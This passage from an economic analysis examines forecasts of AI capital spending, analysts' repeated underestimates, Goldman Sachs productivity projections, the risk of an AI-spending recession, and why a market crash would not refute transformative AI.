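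Wachter and Wachter respond to the first problem by repeating their calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so the high result doesn't come from adding up five companies' rival plans. But the repeated calculation doesn't correct for defensive spending, which would also raise each company's figure. They also point out that some errors would make the estimate too low, since cautious managers and companies trying to protect a monopoly may invest too little.

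*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) describes Apple's AI strategy as relatively cautious, with no jump in spending comparable to those at other rich technology companies. It also notes that Apple's share price held up better than several others when investors worried about an AI bubble. Apple may expect less from AI, or it may believe that its phone business is safe whichever companies lead in AI. In either case, the evidence from spending reflects decisions at a small number of companies. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) found that all the growth in capital and research spending among listed US firms came from the largest companies that were positive about AI.

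### Analysts' record on AI spending

Investment analysts have underestimated this boom every time they have forecast it. Goldman Sachs reports that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, the average forecast implied that the big AI spenders would increase capital spending by about 20%. Spending grew by more than 50% in both years. In December 2025 analysts expected capital spending of $527 billion in 2026, but four companies alone now plan to spend at least $720 billion.

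The next table compares the analysts' forecasts with a simple rule that spending will grow as fast as it did the year before. The rule's forecasts and the outcomes are based on Wachter and Wachter's figures for five companies, which may not be exactly the group the analysts were forecasting.

| Year | Analysts' forecast | Same growth as last year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20% | −3% | 51% |
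| 2025 | 20% | 51% | 69% |
| 2026 | 38% | 69% | 98% (company plans) |

The rule was less accurate than the analysts in 2024, when the boom began, but much more accurate in the next two years. The analysts kept expecting growth to fade. It will eventually, but analysts who predict a slowdown every year will deserve little credit when it does.

Forecasts of chip sales were also too low. In May 2023 analysts expected Nvidia to take in about $7.2 billion in the following quarter. Nvidia itself forecast $11 billion, and the result was $13.5 billion. Lisa Su, chief executive of the rival chipmaker AMD, did better over a longer period. In December 2023 she predicted that the market for AI chips in data centres would exceed $400 billion in 2027, having said $150 billion six months earlier. Nvidia's data-centre sales alone, which include networking equipment, are now running at $430 billion a year.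 Su had an interest in predicting a large market, but she also knew what customers planned to order.

Longer-term forecasts may contain the same mistake as the analysts' forecasts. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* cites a 2026 Goldman Sachs model in which annual AI spending rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or about 16% a year. The big AI companies already plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). If they do so next year, about 60% of the model's five-year increase will happen in one year.

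### Goldman Sachs on AI and growth

Banks also employ economists, who make broader forecasts. In 2023, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that generative AI could eventually raise world output by 7% and add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the ten years after firms had widely adopted it. They didn't say exactly when firms would reach that point.

In June 2024 the bank published a report called *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* Jim Covello, the bank's head of stock research, argued that AI wasn't designed to solve problems complex enough to justify the roughly $1 trillion that companies were expected to spend on it. In the same report Joseph Briggs, who had co-written the 2023 estimate, predicted that AI would raise US productivity by 9% and GDP by 6.1% within a decade. By 2025 the bank's economists were forecasting a productivity gain of about 15%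 once firms had fully adopted AI.

The eventual gain hardly changed across these forecasts, since 1.5 points a year for ten years comes to about 16%. The timing is much less definite, which makes the forecast hard to score, because weak productivity growth in any one year can always mean that adoption is still under way.

Covello's doubts about capability have held up poorly, now that the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is still unclear whether he was right about returns. AI shares and bonds fell in October 2026. *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case* (Ma, 2026) quoted an economist who said firms using AI had been slow to see a payoff, implying "a growing reluctance to pay for AI services".

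### Incentives, short horizons and borrowed evidence

Analysts' spending forecasts were too low, and caution is a likely explanation. An analyst who makes a bold forecast and is wrong alone may lose their job, while one who is wrong along with everyone else usually keeps it. Banks earn fees when companies sell shares and bonds to pay for data centres, but that gives them a reason to encourage optimism about AI, so it can't explain the low forecasts. The forecasts also cover only a short period, which makes them almost useless as a guide to AGI in 2035.

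Some investment research repeats other people's forecasts. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* bases its advice on the survey by Karger and colleagues, so it adds no independent evidence about growth. It also says 61% of economists expect moderate or rapid AI progress, when 61% is the average *probability* economists gave to those two scenarios. Other research draws stronger conclusions from markets than the evidence allows. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026) suggests that high long-term bond yields reflect investors' expectation that AI will raise growth, but government borrowing and other causes could also explain those yields. AllianceBernstein also thinks the likely size of AI's productivity gains is unclear.

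A few investors do trade on short timelines. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by about 2027, started a hedge fund of the same name in 2024. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025. But Goldman Sachs's group of AI infrastructure shares returned 44% over most of 2025, so an investor could have earned a large return that year just by owning the sector. Such a fund can also profit from the construction boom even if its AGI forecast is wrong. Better evidence would come from positions that pay off only if AI becomes far more capable than most investors expect.

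### AI spending and the next recession

Many economists now see the AI boom as a risk. In a late November 2026 survey by the *Financial Times* and Chicago's Booth business school, macroeconomists named a collapse in AI spending as the likely cause of the next recession, according to Econbrowser. Their most common answer for when that recession would begin was 2029 or later.

The answer about the cause is conditional on a recession happening. An economist who sees a 10% chance of a recession next year, and a 40% chance that AI spending would be to blame if there were one, sees only a 4% chance of a recession caused by AI spending. The survey is therefore compatible with the view of the research firm Capital Economics that a fall in AI investment would reduce US growth but probably not cause a recession if demand for AI services holds up (EconoTimes, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could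 Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*, 2026). The firm expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028, and thinks Taiwan and South Korea, which supply much of the equipment, would suffer more.

Furman's estimates also suggest that the direct damage would be limited. He estimated that the boom had raised US GDP by about 0.6%, including the effect of higher share prices. The economy ordinarily grows that much in less than four months. Falling share prices and bad loans could do more harm. Technology companies make up between a third and half of the S&P 500's value. AI firms also finance one another, and Econbrowser cites an estimate that Nvidia alone accounts for about $700 billion in commitments between companies.

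### Why a crash wouldn't refute transformative AI

Investors can be right about a technology and still lose money on it. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting on a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, lists the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway bubble of the 1840s and the dot-com boom. In each case, a real breakthrough attracted more money than it could repay, and the boom ended in a recession. Canals, railways and the internet all stayed in use, and US productivity kept growing quickly until 2005, five years after dot-com shares began to fall.

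A modest delay could cause a crash. If investors require a 10% return and come to expect the same profits three years later than before, those profits are worth 25% less today. If transformative AI arrived in 2035 instead of 2032, a company that had borrowed heavily could go bankrupt before the profits came. Higher interest rates or stronger competition between AI companies could also lower share prices without making AI less useful.

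A crash should still change a forecast somewhat. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI by 2040 a 30% chance. They think a crash before then is 50% likely if it is coming and 80% likely if it isn't. After a crash, their estimate should fall to:

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 21%

The reason for the crash matters more than the size of the fall. If prices collapsed while people kept using more AI and models kept improving, the forecaster would have little reason to lower the estimate even to 21%. If customers cancelled their contracts because AI couldn't do the work, the estimate should fall much lower. A crash could also delay AI directly, because laboratories need investors' money to pay for the next generation of chips.
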